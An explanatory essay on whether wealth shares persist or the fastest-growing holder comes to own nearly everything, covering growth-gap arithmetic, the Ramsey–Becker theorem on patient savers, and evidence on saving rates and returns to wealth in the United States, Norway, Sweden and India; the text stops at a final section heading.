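# Do Initial Wealth Shares Persist, or Does the Fastest-Growing Holder End Up Owning Almost Everything?

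## How a growth gap turns into a change in wealth shares

If two fortunes keep growing at different yearly rates, the faster-growing one eventually makes up nearly all of their combined total, however small it was at the start. This has rarely happened, though. Families, leading firms and rich nations have usually lost their lead long before they owned everything. Proposed reasons include heirs, taxes, wars, new competitors and the wages of people who own little.

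Some writers expect differences in growth rates to determine who owns most wealth in the future. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that once machines can do all work, almost all wealth will end up with the rich people, or their heirs, who save the most and invest for the long run, unless governments tax capital heavily. A related forecast includes AI systems among the owners. Both are claims about how fast different owners' wealth will grow and how long the differences can last.

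### The growth of one fortune

A holder is any unit whose wealth can be tracked over time: a person, a family, a trust, a firm, a nation or possibly an AI system. A holder's wealth is the market value of what it owns minus what it owes, and its wealth share is its wealth divided by the total wealth of all holders. Capital is narrower than wealth. Trammell and Patel define it as everything productive besides labour, such as the chair and scissors in a barber shop, so a painting is part of its owner's wealth but is not capital.

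The return on wealth is what a holder's assets earn in a year from interest, dividends, rent and price rises, as a percentage of their value. The saving rate is the share of income the holder does not spend. Conventions differ on whether price rises count as income. Zucman's lecture notes, *The rise of capital inequality and the decline in capital taxation*, keep them separate from income, so next year's wealth is the sum of this year's wealth and saving, multiplied by one plus the rate of price gains.

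National income splits into a labour share, which goes to workers, and a capital share, which goes to owners of capital. According to Trammell and Patel, the capital share has ranged between 20 and 40 percent in the developed world. Piketty, in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), distinguishes this split from the distribution of income among individuals. If everyone owned the same amount of capital, a rise in the capital share would not make anyone richer than anyone else.

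Over one year, then, a holder's wealth changes as follows:

*change in wealth = returns + wages − spending − taxes − gifts made (net of gifts received) − losses*

A holder's growth rate is the change in their wealth over the year divided by their wealth at the start of it. A household with 500,000 dollars that earns 5 percent on it, brings in 80,000 in wages, spends 75,000 and pays 20,000 in tax ends the year 10,000 dollars richer, a growth rate of 2 percent. For a fortune of a billion dollars, the same wages would be negligible, so the growth rate is the return minus spending, tax, gifts and losses as a share of the fortune. Small fortunes can grow very fast as long as their holders have wages to save from. Somebody who starts with 1,000 dollars and saves another 1,000 has a growth rate of 100 percent.

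Blanchet (2022), in *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution*, writes nearly the same budget but divides every amount by average national income. That average grows at the economy's rate, *g*, so *g* is subtracted from the return, *r*. A person's relative wealth then changes by labour income, plus (*r* − *g*) times wealth, minus consumption, plus a random term for luck. In Zucman's example, the return is 4 percent and the economy grows at 1 percent, so someone who lives entirely off capital must save a quarter of their capital income for their wealth to grow as fast as the economy.

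### The share equation

Write $W_i$ for the wealth of holder $i$, $x_i$ for its share and $h_i$ for its growth rate. A share is a ratio, and a ratio grows at the rate of its top minus the rate of its bottom. The top grows at $h_i$. The bottom is total wealth, and it grows at the average of all the holders' growth rates, with each holder counted in proportion to its wealth. Call that average $\bar h$. Then

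$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(h_i - \bar h), \qquad \bar h = \sum_j x_j h_j .$$

A holder gains share only by outgrowing the average. Growing quickly is not enough, and a fortune can double while its share falls. With just two holders the equation reduces to

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_1(1-x_1)(h_1 - h_2),$$

which is the form that *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) derives for the capital behind two competing styles of trading. Biologists know it as the replicator equation. The difference $h_1 - h_2$ is the growth gap. At a gap of 2 percentage points, a holder with 1 percent of all wealth gains only about 0.02 points of share in a year. At half of all wealth it gains half a point a year, and as it nears 100 percent the gains dwindle again because there is little left to take.

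Working with the ratio of the two fortunes is easier than working with shares. A growth rate is the yearly change in the logarithm of wealth, so the logarithm of the ratio changes each year by exactly the gap, and over $T$ years by the sum of all the gaps:

$$\ln\frac{W_1(T)}{W_2(T)} = \ln\frac{W_1(0)}{W_2(0)} + \int_0^T (h_1 - h_2)\,dt .$$

Suppose one holder has 1 percent of all wealth and everyone else together has 99 percent. To own half, the holder must raise the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's from 1/99 to 1. The logarithm of that ratio must rise by ln 99, or about 4.6, which takes about 230 years if the growth gap is 0.02 a year and about 46 years if it is 0.10.

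| Lasting gap | Years from 1% to 10% | to 50% | to 90% | to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 480 | 919 | 1,358 | 1,838 |
| 2 points | 120 | 230 | 340 | 460 |
| 10 points | 24 | 46 | 68 | 92 |

(These figures assume continuous compounding. Ordinary yearly compounding at 5 percent against 3 gives 239 years to one half instead of 230.)

The starting share matters surprisingly little. At a 2-point growth gap, a holder that begins with 0.01 percent of wealth needs about 460 years to reach half, only twice as long as one that begins with 1 percent. The size of the gap and how long it lasts matter more. If some of the other holders grow faster than others, they make up more and more of the rest, and the average growth rate of the rest rises. A lead therefore lasts only if the holder also outgrows its fastest rival. A holder who beats today's average by 2 points may be losing ground to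 a small rival who beats it by 3.

The gap also doesn't have to be positive every year. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) describe a market where traders bet each period on which of two states, A or B, will occur. The traders save at the same rate and differ only in the probabilities they assign to the states. When A occurs, the log ratio of two traders' wealth changes by the log of the ratio of the probabilities they had put on A, and likewise for B. Suppose the states are equally likely, one trader knows this, and the other puts A at 60 percent. The log ratio of the better-informed trader's wealth to the other's falls by about 0.18 after each A and rises by about 0.22 after each B. It falls half the time but still rises by 0.02 a period on average, the same as the 2-point gap in the table. Blume and Easley show that if exactly one trader has the correct probabilities,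 that trader's share of wealth tends to 1.

### When the gap adds up to everything

The long-run outcome depends on the sum of the growth gaps over time. If the sum grows without limit, the leader's share approaches 100 percent (dominance). If it levels off at a finite value, the ratio of the holders' wealth does too, and their shares settle at new values.

If the growth gap shrinks over time, the outcome depends on whether its sum over all future years is finite. If the gap starts at 2 percentage points and halves about every 35 years, the sum is about 1, or 100 percentage points. The ratio of the holder's wealth to everyone else's then grows to about 2.7 times its initial value, and a holder who starts with 1 percent of all wealth levels off at about 2.7 percent. If the gap shrinks more slowly, from 2 points to 1 after 50 years, two-thirds of a point after 100, and so on in the same pattern,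 the sum grows without limit and the holder's share approaches 100 percent. But the share takes 4,900 years to reach half, so a correct proof of eventual dominance gives us almost no information about the next few centuries.

A growth gap often shrinks because the faster-growing holder's share has increased. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, the advantage of one trading style falls linearly as the style spreads. If the advantage is 2 percentage points when the style is rare and zero once it has 30 percent of the capital, its share settles at 30 percent, because it gains share below that level and loses share above it.

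Wages can have a similar effect across a whole economy. People who save from their pay add an amount to their wealth that does not depend on how much they already own, so the smaller their share of wealth, the faster their wealth grows in percentage terms. According to Zucman, in the long run and with no price effects, a group's share of wealth equals its share of income times its saving rate relative to the average. A top group with 20 percent of income and twice the average saving rate ends up with 40 percent of wealth. Lieberknecht and Vermeulen (2022), in *Wealth and income inequality in the long run*, found that top wealth shares and top income shares moved together over the past century in France and the United States, and they explain the link by this same ratio of saving rates. The formula takes income shares as given, but a group's income rises with its wealth. If there were no wages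 and everyone earned the same return, each group's share of income would equal its share of wealth, and a group that persistently saved at a higher rate than the others would see its share keep rising toward 100 percent.

In other cases, being ahead itself causes faster growth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. Even if all countries follow the same growth curve, the one that started ahead is always on a steeper part of it, so the gap widens until that country has more than 99 percent of world output. Laggards might keep up by copying technology, an objection Forethought finds fairly convincing.

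The running sum may also swing back and forth without ever settling. *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari, 2017) describes two equally inaccurate traders who take turns in the lead forever. Neither dominates or vanishes, where vanishing means that a trader's share of consumption tends to zero. A third trader who always copies the current leader does vanish, because each switch comes slightly late and the small losses add up.

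### Concentration, lasting leads and dominance

Most inequality statistics measure something weaker than dominance. Concentration rises when a top group of fixed size, such as the richest 400 households, owns a growing share of wealth, whoever is in it. A lead persists when the same holder stays at or near the top. A family could persist in this sense by keeping a steady 3 percent of a country's wealth for centuries, without moving toward owning everything. Concentration can also rise while nearly all the members of the top group are replaced.

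The last of these is close to what happened in the United States. Gomez (2019), in *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality*, reports that fewer than 10 percent of the households on the 1983 *Forbes* list of the 400 richest were still on it in 2017. Over the same period, the top 400's share of wealth grew strongly. Gomez attributes 1.9 percent a year of that growth to households already at the top outgrowing the economy, and 2.3 percent to rising households replacing falling ones. The growth gap was therefore about 2 points, as in the table above, but it applied to whichever households were in the top 400 at the time, and no household could count on keeping it.

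Turnover alone can raise the top share. In Blanchet's thought experiment, nobody's wealth grows on average and everybody is as likely to go up as down. Many more people have slightly under a billion dollars than slightly over, so more of them cross the line upward than downward, and the number of billionaires rises. The effect weakens as inequality grows, because fewer households are close enough to the threshold to cross it. Gomez estimates that the contribution of turnover fell from 3.2 percent a year in the 1980s to 1.5 percent in the 2010s, and that about half of the fall came from this thinning out of households near the threshold.

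Researchers still disagree about how much of the rise in top US wealth shares came from turnover. Gomez (2023), in *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares*, attributes half of it to entry to and exit from the *Forbes* list, counting deaths and population growth separately. Zheng (2021), using a different panel of wealthy households, attributes over 80 percent to displacement by newcomers and finds that the wealth of incumbents grew at about the same rate as everyone's. Blanchet also finds a great deal of mobility, but ranks higher saving at the top as the largest cause, followed by higher returns and then more unequal pay. Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a cause. Blanchet asks what would have happened if each factor had stayed at its 1980 level, so turnover that was always high does not count as a cause of the rise.

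Following the same households through time can also mislead if they are selected by their final wealth. *Why are the wealthiest so wealthy* finds that the richest 0.1 percent of households aged 50 to 54 hold about 124 times average wealth, and that these same households held about 7 times the average in their mid-20s. Their wealth therefore grew over 10 percentage points a year faster than the average for more than 25 years. At that rate, a holder with 1 percent of all wealth would own more than half in under 50 years. But because the study selects households that had already become the richest, their record shows that very large gaps can last for much of a working life and gives little reason to expect the same gap over the next 25 years.

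### What sets the gap

Trammell and Patel name four conditions under which income inequality would level off even after full automation: everyone faces the same tax rate, saves at the same rate, earns the same return and suffers no shocks to wealth. Every fortune would then grow at the same rate. Differences in saving are the simplest source of a growth gap, since a holder who spends less accumulates wealth faster even with no other advantage. Larger fortunes may also earn higher returns. Risk complicates the comparison because an investment with a high average return can still have a poor typical result. How quickly people who start with little can build wealth depends on the return on wealth, the growth of the economy and the level of wages. Over generations, heirs divide or spend fortunes, governments tax or confiscate them, and new firms take customers from old ones. Poorer nations can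 grow faster than rich ones by adopting methods that already exist. Full automation would change several of these factors at once, wages most of all, whether people or AI systems owned the machines.

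## Saving: the theorem that the most patient holder ends up with everything

How much a household saves depends partly on its discount rate, which measures how much less it values enjoyment for each year it has to wait. A household with a discount rate of 3 percent values a pleasure a year away about 3 percent less than the same pleasure today. Patient households have low discount rates. Under a short list of assumptions, the most patient household in an economy ends up owning all the capital, even if its discount rate is only slightly below everyone else's.

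The idea goes back to the closing pages of Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). Ramsey imagined families that live forever, each with its own constant discount rate, in a country with a fixed amount of labour. Each addition to capital raises output by less than the one before, so the interest rate falls as capital accumulates. Ramsey also supposed that some finite income would give anybody the greatest possible enjoyment, which he called bliss, and that nobody could live on less than some minimum. Families whose discount rate is below the interest rate save until they reach bliss. The rest overspend and borrow until the interest on their debts leaves them only the minimum. Society therefore splits into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

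Ramsey only sketched the argument, which economists came to call the Ramsey conjecture. In his version, many families could own capital, since families stop saving once they reach bliss. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model*, proved a starker version, in which people always want to consume more and nobody can borrow against future wages. In the steady state, where capital, wages and the return on capital have stopped changing, the return equals the lowest discount rate in the population. The household with that discount rate owns all the capital, and the others live on their wages.

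### Two households, at 3 and 4 percent

Suppose there are only two households, a patient one with a discount rate of 3 percent and an impatient one with a rate of 4 percent. They earn the same wage and the same return. Suppose also that a 1 percent rise in consumption is worth the same to a household however much it already consumes. Each household then does best by letting its consumption grow at the return minus its own discount rate:

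$$\frac{1}{c_i}\frac{dc_i}{dt} = r - \rho_i ,$$

where $c_i$ is the household's consumption and $\rho_i$ its discount rate.

When capital is scarce and the return is 6 percent, the patient household's consumption grows by 3 percent a year and the impatient household's by 2 percent. Both save, so capital accumulates and the return falls. At 4 percent, the impatient household is content to hold its consumption constant, but the patient household still wants to save, so the return keeps falling. At 3.5 percent, the impatient household prefers consumption that shrinks by half a percent a year, and it runs down its capital to consume more now and less later. At 3 percent, the patient household stops saving. The impatient household would still like to spend more than it earns, but it has no capital left and cannot borrow, so it spends its wage each year.

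The economy cannot settle at any return other than 3 percent. Above 3 percent, the patient household adds to its capital, which pushes the return down. Below 3 percent, both households want to reduce their capital, which pushes the return back up.

While both households own capital, the patient one's consumption grows 1 percentage point a year faster than the other's, whatever the return on capital. At that pace, the ratio of their consumption doubles about every 70 years. The impatient household's planned consumption keeps falling while its wage does not, so its capital runs out on a definite date, when its consumption has fallen to the level of its wage.

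If the return is already at 3 percent and the wage is constant, the formula above gives the date when an impatient household runs out of capital. A household with capital worth 10 years' wages runs out after about 51 years, and one with 100 years' wages after about 167 years. These periods are short compared with most of those in the earlier table of growth gaps.

Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved the general result that when time runs continuously, as in Ramsey's paper, the most patient household owns the whole capital stock from some finite date on. Models that divide time into separate periods have exceptions. If extra capital lowers the return so sharply that total capital income falls, the economy may swing between periods of plentiful capital with low returns and periods of scarce capital with high ones. An impatient household can then find it worthwhile to save just before each period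 of high returns, so it never gives up owning capital permanently. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* reviews conditions that guarantee that the capital stock settles down. One is that total capital income always rises with the capital stock, and another is that employers pay wages before production.

Owning all the capital is also less than owning everything. If the capital share is 30 percent, Becker's patient household receives 30 percent of national income plus its own wage, and the other households receive the rest as wages. The ban on borrowing protects those wages. In Ramsey's version, households can borrow against their future earnings, and the less patient ones end up paying most of their wages as interest. Full automation could also leave them with little income if it drove wages toward zero.

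### What lets several owners survive

A household stops accumulating when the return it receives equals its own discount rate. If two households have discount rates of 3 and 4 percent and receive the same return, only one of them can hold a constant, positive amount of capital. An exception to the theorem requires that households receive different after-tax returns, that their discount rates change, or that new households keep replacing old ones before the process finishes.

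*Progressive taxation and income inequality in dynamic competitive equilibrium* (Sarte 1997) shows that households with different discount rates can all keep an income from capital if tax rates rise with income. Suppose the return before tax is 5 percent. An impatient household with a discount rate of 4 percent stops saving when the tax on an extra dollar of income reaches 20 percent, because its return after tax is then 4 percent. A patient household with a discount rate of 3 percent keeps saving until that tax reaches 40 percent, so it ends up richer. Sarte also found that a more progressive tax can go together with more income inequality.

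This escape depends on tax rates that keep rising with income. Most income taxes have a top bracket, where every household faces the same rate on an extra dollar. If the top rate is 37 percent, the patient household keeps saving until the return before tax falls to about 4.8 percent. The impatient household can then keep its wealth only up to the point where its own rate on an extra dollar is about 16 percent, which leaves it with some wealth but far less than the patient household.

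Patience may change with wealth. In a model that Uzawa published in 1968, a household's discount rate rises with its consumption, so the rich become less patient and the poor more patient. The rate of the household that started at 3 percent might rise to 3.5 as it prospers, while the other household's rate falls to 3.5, and both could then hold their wealth steady at the same return. Lucas and Stokey (1984) built a more general model of this type in *Optimal growth with many consumers*. According to Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, households in that model with the same tastes but different starting wealth end up equally wealthy, because the poor ones accumulate wealth and the rich ones spend theirs.

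Andolfatto and Redekop doubt that people behave like this, because those who have built up wealth do not seem to accumulate less as they grow richer. If wealth makes people more patient, as Irving Fisher suggested in 1930, changes in patience widen the wealth gap between households. Hayashi (2020), in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, models a case in which households can become more patient by spending on things such as education, but the effect wears off unless they keep spending. Households that start with enough wealth and patience invest in more patience, save more and grow richer without limit. Those below a certain dividing line stop investing, become less patient and eventually lose everything. Households again split into Ramsey's two classes, but their starting wealth and patience now determine which class they join. Hayashi shows that this also happens when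 capital has diminishing returns, as long as they diminish slowly enough.

The remaining exceptions arise because people die and new people arrive. Ramsey considered a society of people who care nothing for their heirs. They start work with no capital, save while they are young and spend all their savings before they die. Patient people hold more than impatient ones when their wealth peaks, but nobody's fortune lasts long enough to crowd out the others. The conjecture therefore applies only to dynasties in which each generation is as patient as the last.

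Andolfatto and Redekop dropped that requirement. In their model, each person faces a fixed chance of death every year and leaves everything to a descendant whose patience is drawn at random. Patient people accumulate wealth until they die, but their heirs are on average less patient. Wealth stays unequal, and its distribution stabilizes without one family owning everything. If half of all heirs are patient enough to accumulate, the chance that ten in a row will be is about one in a thousand. The model overstates turnover if parents pass on their habits or put the money in a trust that an impatient heir cannot spend.

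New households can have a similar effect even if nobody dies. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) studied a growing population in which every newcomer starts with no capital and existing households do not take newcomers into account. They assume that capital and labour are substitutes in production. Newcomers keep spreading the capital stock more thinly, so the return on capital can stay above the lowest discount rate indefinitely. If it stays only a little above, the most patient households still own all the capital, but if it also stays above the next-lowest discount rate, somewhat less patient households build up wealth too. They found that public debt, a wage tax or a capital subsidy can each move the economy from the first outcome to the second. Public debt absorbs some of patient households' savings, which holds up the return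 for everyone else.

Becker also assumes that each household takes the return on capital as given. That is reasonable for one household among millions but odd for one that owns nearly all the capital, because its own saving drives the return down. Such an owner might save less to keep the return high, and a return of 4 percent or more would let the impatient household keep its capital.

### Do the rich save more?

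The theorem can describe real economies only if the people who save most are also the ones who own most. In *Do the Rich Save More?*, Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004) used three large American surveys and found that saving rates rise strongly with lifetime income. Using lifetime income matters because people save much of the windfall from an unusually good year, which makes those with high incomes in a single year look thriftier than they are.

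Patience does not seem to be the whole explanation, though. Dynan and colleagues found little support for theories that rely on discount rates alone. The data fit better with theories in which people save against bad luck and medical bills, save to leave something to their heirs, or save less because public benefits go only to people with few assets. Carroll (2000) argues in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* that the richest households save more than any plan for future spending can explain, including spending by their heirs. Carroll thinks the simplest explanation is that they value wealth for its own sake or for the power and status it brings. A household with these motives would keep saving at returns too low to attract an ordinary patient household, and so could end up with everything in Ramsey's model without having the lowest discount rate.

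Saving rates rise even more steeply when people are ranked by wealth. Saez and Zucman (2016), in *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913*, estimate that over the past century the bottom 90 percent of American families by wealth have saved about 3 percent of their income on average, the next 9 percent about 15 percent, and the top 1 percent between 20 and 25 percent. The saving rate of the bottom 90 percent fell from between 5 and 10 percent around 1980 to about minus 5 percent in the mid-2000s, as families took on more mortgage debt. Saez and Zucman calculate that if this rate had stayed at 3 percent from 1986 to 2012, the bottom 90 percent would have owned about 30 percent of the country's wealth in 2012 instead of 23 percent.

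These estimates come from group totals. Saez and Zucman compare the top 1 percent in one year with the top 1 percent in the next and count any change in wealth not due to asset prices as saving, even though some families have moved in or out of the group. Van Langenhove (2025), in *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States*, followed the same households from 2001 to 2021 and concluded that the group method understates saving at nearly every level of wealth. The error is largest in the middle, so the method exaggerates the difference between the middle and the top. Comparing groups can still explain the share of the top 1 percent, but it doesn't reliably show whether a particular household's wealth is growing faster than that of others.

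Van Langenhove also separated active saving (income from work, interest, dividends and benefits, minus taxes and consumption) from passive saving (capital gains and inheritances or gifts). For the richest tenth of households, over 80 percent of saving is passive, and almost all of that is capital gains. As a share of the resources a household receives, active saving is roughly level across the upper half of the distribution and declines at the top. According to Van Langenhove, the pattern is similar in the Norwegian administrative records that Fagereng, Holm, Moll and Natvik studied. Total saving rises strongly with wealth, but the saving rate is close to flat when capital gains are excluded.

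The conflict with Saez and Zucman is partly about bookkeeping. They count a company's retained profits as saving by its shareholders. In a household survey, those profits appear only as a capital gain, through a higher share price. A rich family whose company reinvests all its earnings is therefore a heavy saver in their figures but an ordinary one in the survey. Bookkeeping probably does not explain the whole conflict, however. *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compares American households' wealth in 2022 with their lifetime earnings. Excluding accumulated capital gains, the ratio of wealth to lifetime earnings is flat over most of the distribution but still higher in the top tenth.

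### Why unspent gains still widen shares

A flat saving rate doesn't keep wealth shares stable if some holders have capital gains and don't spend them. Take two households with 10 million dollars each. One owns shares that pay 2 percent in dividends and rise in price by 4 percent a year. The other has a bank deposit that pays 2 percent. Each receives 200,000 dollars, spends 180,000 and saves 20,000, a saving rate of 10 percent. The shareholder's wealth grows by 4.2 percent that year and the depositor's by 0.2 percent. If the capital gain is counted as income, the shareholder has saved 420,000 out of 600,000 dollars, or 70 percent. The gap in growth would vanish if the shareholder sold enough shares each year to spend the gain.

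Small differences in asset price growth matter over long periods. Saez and Zucman give the example of an economy growing at 2 percent a year in which the assets of the top 1 percent rise in price 1 point faster than average. To keep its share of wealth steady, the group's wealth must grow by 2 percent a year. Price gains supply half of that growth, so the same flow of saving can sustain a fortune about twice as large, as if the group had doubled its saving rate. This price advantage cannot last if the group comes to own everything, because its assets are then the whole market and cannot rise faster than average.

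Saving rates out of income are an unreliable guide to how fast a household's wealth grows, because the same amount saved from wages increases a small stock of wealth by a larger percentage. In Van Langenhove's American data, wealth grows by about 12 percent a year for households just below the middle, 8 percent for those further up and 10 to 11 percent for the richest fifth. Comparable Swedish figures for 2000 to 2007 fall from 11.4 percent just below the middle to under 7.4 percent in the top tenth. By these figures, the wealth of the rich grows little or no faster than that of other households.

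However, both sets of figures rank households by their wealth at the end of each period, so the middle includes many families that have just climbed into it. When Van Langenhove leaves out everyone who changed rank, the growth in the middle disappears, but most of the growth in the top tenth remains. Households that stayed rich pulled away from those that stayed in the middle, mainly through unspent gains.

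How long such gains can continue depends on their source. A company that reinvests its profits well can keep raising its own value for decades. A fall in interest rates also raises share prices, because buyers will pay more for the same dividends. But interest rates cannot fall forever, so these gains raise their owners' share of wealth once and then stop.

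## Returns: whether larger holders earn more on each unit of wealth

The larger a household's gains, the further it pulls ahead by leaving them unspent. Piketty thought it perfectly possible that wealthier people earn higher returns on average, and warned that this could make fortunes diverge radically.

The early evidence came mostly from institutions, because few tax offices record what people own. By Piketty's figures, American university endowments of under 100 million dollars earned 6.2 percent a year after inflation and costs between 1980 and 2010. Those above a billion earned 8.8 percent, and Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned 10.2 percent. Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020), in *Rich Pickings?*, studied 28 years of returns at American charitable foundations and found that the wealthier ones also earned more. But the foundations' exposure to the stock market fully explained their returns,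 and the study found no sign of exceptional skill.

### What people earn in Norway and Sweden

Norway taxes wealth, so its residents must report what they own, and banks and other institutions supply most of the figures. Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020) used these records for all taxpayers from 2004 to 2015 in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*. To calculate each person's return for each year, they took the income and gains from all assets, subtracted interest on debts, and divided the result by the value of the assets.

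Weighted by wealth, the average return after inflation was 3.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points. With everyone counted equally, the average was close to zero and the standard deviation was 22.1 points, because people with little or negative net worth earned much lower returns.

Annual returns on net worth were about 18 percentage points higher for people at the 90th percentile of net worth than for people at the 10th. Most of that gap came from debt. A person at the 10th percentile owed about 32,000 dollars more than they owned, and consumer loans cost 9.6 percent a year after inflation. Taxes, including relief on interest payments, cut the gap to 10 points. For financial wealth alone (deposits, bonds and shares), the gap was 1.6 points.

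The gap between the middle and the top matters more for who ends up owning most of a country, because people in debt own almost none of it to begin with. In Fagereng and colleagues' formula, the lasting part of a person's after-tax return rises by 0.03 percentage points with each percentile of wealth, so it is about 1.5 points higher at the 99th percentile than at the median. This linear formula probably understates returns at the very top, where they rise faster because the richest own more of the country's unlisted companies. Holdings in such companies earned 10.4 percent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 52 percentage points.

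Bach and colleagues had the full balance sheet of every Swedish household from 2000 to 2007, down to each bank account, share, property and private firm. Because a few years of market returns reveal little about long-run returns, they estimated each portfolio's expected return from how strongly its assets move with the wider markets. Investors demand higher returns for risks they cannot diversify away. The expected return on net wealth was 4.5 to 5 percentage points above the yield on one-month Treasury bills across the broad middle of the distribution, and 8.3 points above it in the top 0.01 percent. Households between the 99th and 99.5th percentiles could expect about 2.1 points a year more than the median bracket, and the top 0.01 percent about 3.8 points more.

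### Skill, access or pay for risk

The two teams disagree about why wealthier people earn higher returns. Bach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to risk that other people seem unwilling or unable to take, and found no evidence that the rich pick better stocks. Fagereng and colleagues agree that risk matters but think knowledge and talent matter too. In their data, wealth, portfolio mix, exposure to risk and personal characteristics explain about a third of the variation in returns. Including a constant advantage or handicap for each person raises that share to half. The person at the 90th percentile of this personal component earns 7.7 percentage points a year more than the person at the 10th.

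One test uses bank deposits in Norway, which the state insures up to about 260,000 dollars, so nobody can earn more by taking more risk. Returns on insured deposits still differed persistently between people, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. Larger balances earned higher returns. People with more schooling also earned more, partly because they chose banks that paid better rates.

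Bach and colleagues object to how the Norwegian study measures returns on private companies. It divides a company's accounting profit by its tax value, and if that value is too low, the owner's return looks too high. They also argue that averaging one person's returns over so few years can't separate skill from luck, and that Norwegians own unusually few shares, so differences in risk explain less of the variation in their returns. Fagereng and colleagues repeated their own analysis with company values based on listed firms. Returns still rose with wealth across most of the distribution, but the estimates at the very top were lower. The deposit test is good evidence that some people handle money better than others, though it concerns small sums. For large fortunes, the Swedish explanation based on risk seems better supported.

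Access to private markets is often considered a privilege of the rich. Swedish households' stakes in unlisted companies had expected returns 9 to 12 percentage points above Treasury bills, more than even the richest could expect on their listed shares. But Bach and colleagues found that these companies earned no more than their risk would predict. According to Fagereng and colleagues, two American studies disagree about whether private firms earn more than listed ones, though both use the same household survey, one with more recent waves. The Swedish records cover owners who are active in their firms, so they are little help in estimating returns for outsiders who get into a sought-after company early, as some investors in AI firms have.

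Larger holders can also grow faster without earning a higher average return. Campbell, Ramadorai and Ranish (2019), in *Do the Rich Get Richer in the Stock Market?*, followed a random sample of 200,000 Indian share accounts from 2002 to 2011. An account at the 10th percentile shrank from 71 dollars to 60, while one at the 90th grew from 7,274 to 19,258. Unequal returns account for 84 percent of the rise in inequality between accounts. But the smallest tenth of accounts earned an average of 3.0 percent a month above the safe rate, compared with 1.7 percent for the largest tenth, although this difference could be due to chance.

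The large accounts grew faster because they held about 29 stocks on average, while the smallest held one or two. Holding so few stocks makes an account's value swing more widely, which slows compounding because an account that loses half its value has to double to recover. Campbell and colleagues estimate that this advantage of large accounts contributed about as much to inequality as luck, which produced large gains in some small portfolios and large losses in others. Shares held directly are only one part of an Indian household's wealth, so the 84 percent does not apply to wealth as a whole.

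### Size or type of person

A fortune may earn a higher return because of its size or because of who owns it. Economists call the first effect scale dependence and the second type dependence. Scale dependence arises, for example, when a bank pays better rates on large balances. Skill at running companies is an example of type dependence, because it would raise the return on a small fortune as well as a large one.

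Best and Dogra (2023), in *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality*, built a model in which people earn different returns only because they hold different amounts of wealth. Everyone has the same patience and ability, but managing wealth takes time away from paid work. If full-time management adds 5 percentage points to the annual return, it brings in 50 million dollars a year on a fortune of a billion dollars but only 500 dollars on savings of 10,000. The rich therefore manage their wealth, while everyone else takes a job.

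In the long run, a small minority of full-time managers ends up with all the capital. The process is the same as in Becker's model, except that people differ in their returns rather than in their patience.

In the model, narrowing the gap in returns also makes long-run inequality worse. If full-time management adds half a percentage point to returns instead of five, a fortune has to be ten times as large to bring in the same extra income. Some managers would then spend down their wealth, making capital scarcer and raising its return, until a few owners grew rich enough for full-time management to be worthwhile. Best and Dogra suggest that cheap index funds and automated advice could increase inequality in this way. Campbell and colleagues expect cheap diversified funds to slow the growth of inequality in countries like India.

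Both could be right over different periods. Better returns for small savers help them at once, while the opposite effect appears only after the whole capital stock has had time to adjust, and only if households plan over an infinite future, as in Ramsey's model. The evidence for it is thin so far. Best and Dogra point out that inequality rose as fund fees fell in the United States, but that other rich countries had the same innovations without the same rise in inequality.

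Bach and colleagues compared Swedish twins who live in different households to separate the effect of wealth itself from the effect of investor type. Twins invest alike, which is evidence that type matters. But the richer twin also has a higher expected return, by about as much as richer people do in the whole population. Within twin pairs, being in the top 0.01 percent is associated with an expected return on net wealth 3.6 percentage points above that of the median bracket.

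Bach and colleagues estimate that, before subtracting debts, size explains 33 percent of the variation in expected returns, type explains 22 percent, and the rest is temporary. After subtracting debts, size explains 7 percent and type 16 percent. The comparison between twins assumes that whatever made one twin richer did not also change how that twin invests. If a bolder twin got rich by taking risks and kept taking them, the estimates would overstate the effect of size. Bach and colleagues ran several checks that support the assumption.

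### What an heir receives

If larger fortunes earn higher returns because of their size, heirs inherit those returns along with the money. Dividing the estate lowers the returns only slightly. In the Swedish data, the expected return on net wealth is about 0.15 percentage points lower for households in the rest of the top 0.1 percent than for those in the top 0.01 percent. However, heirs must also accept the risk that earned the return, and an heir who sells the family company and buys government bonds loses most of the advantage.

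If some people earn higher returns because of their personal traits, their heirs can inherit the wealth without those traits. Fagereng and colleagues matched fathers with their children and found a correlation of only about 0.08 between the personal components of their returns. When a father's component is 1 point above average, his child's is about 0.13 points above average, on average. People who were in the richest tenth at some time during the study had a personal component 2.6 points above average, compared with only 0.3 points for people whose parents were in the richest tenth. Noise in the short records probably makes the link look somewhat weaker than it is, but a model fitted to American data gave a similar figure of 0.17.

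Because the link between generations is weak, a family's total growth advantage stays finite. Suppose a founder's wealth grows 1 percentage point a year faster than everyone else's for 30 years, and each generation keeps 13 percent of the previous one's advantage. All later generations together then add less than 5 points to the founder's 30, and a family that starts with 1 percent of all wealth levels off at about 1.4 percent. If the advantage came from size and never faded, the family would have 2.7 percent after a century and its share would still be growing.

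A family can try to turn one case into the other by hiring skilled managers. Its returns then depend less on whether a grandchild invests well, and a larger trust can hire better managers at a lower cost per dollar managed. The Norwegian records cover individuals managing their own affairs, so they may overstate how quickly such a family would lose its higher returns.

### Why top shares move so fast

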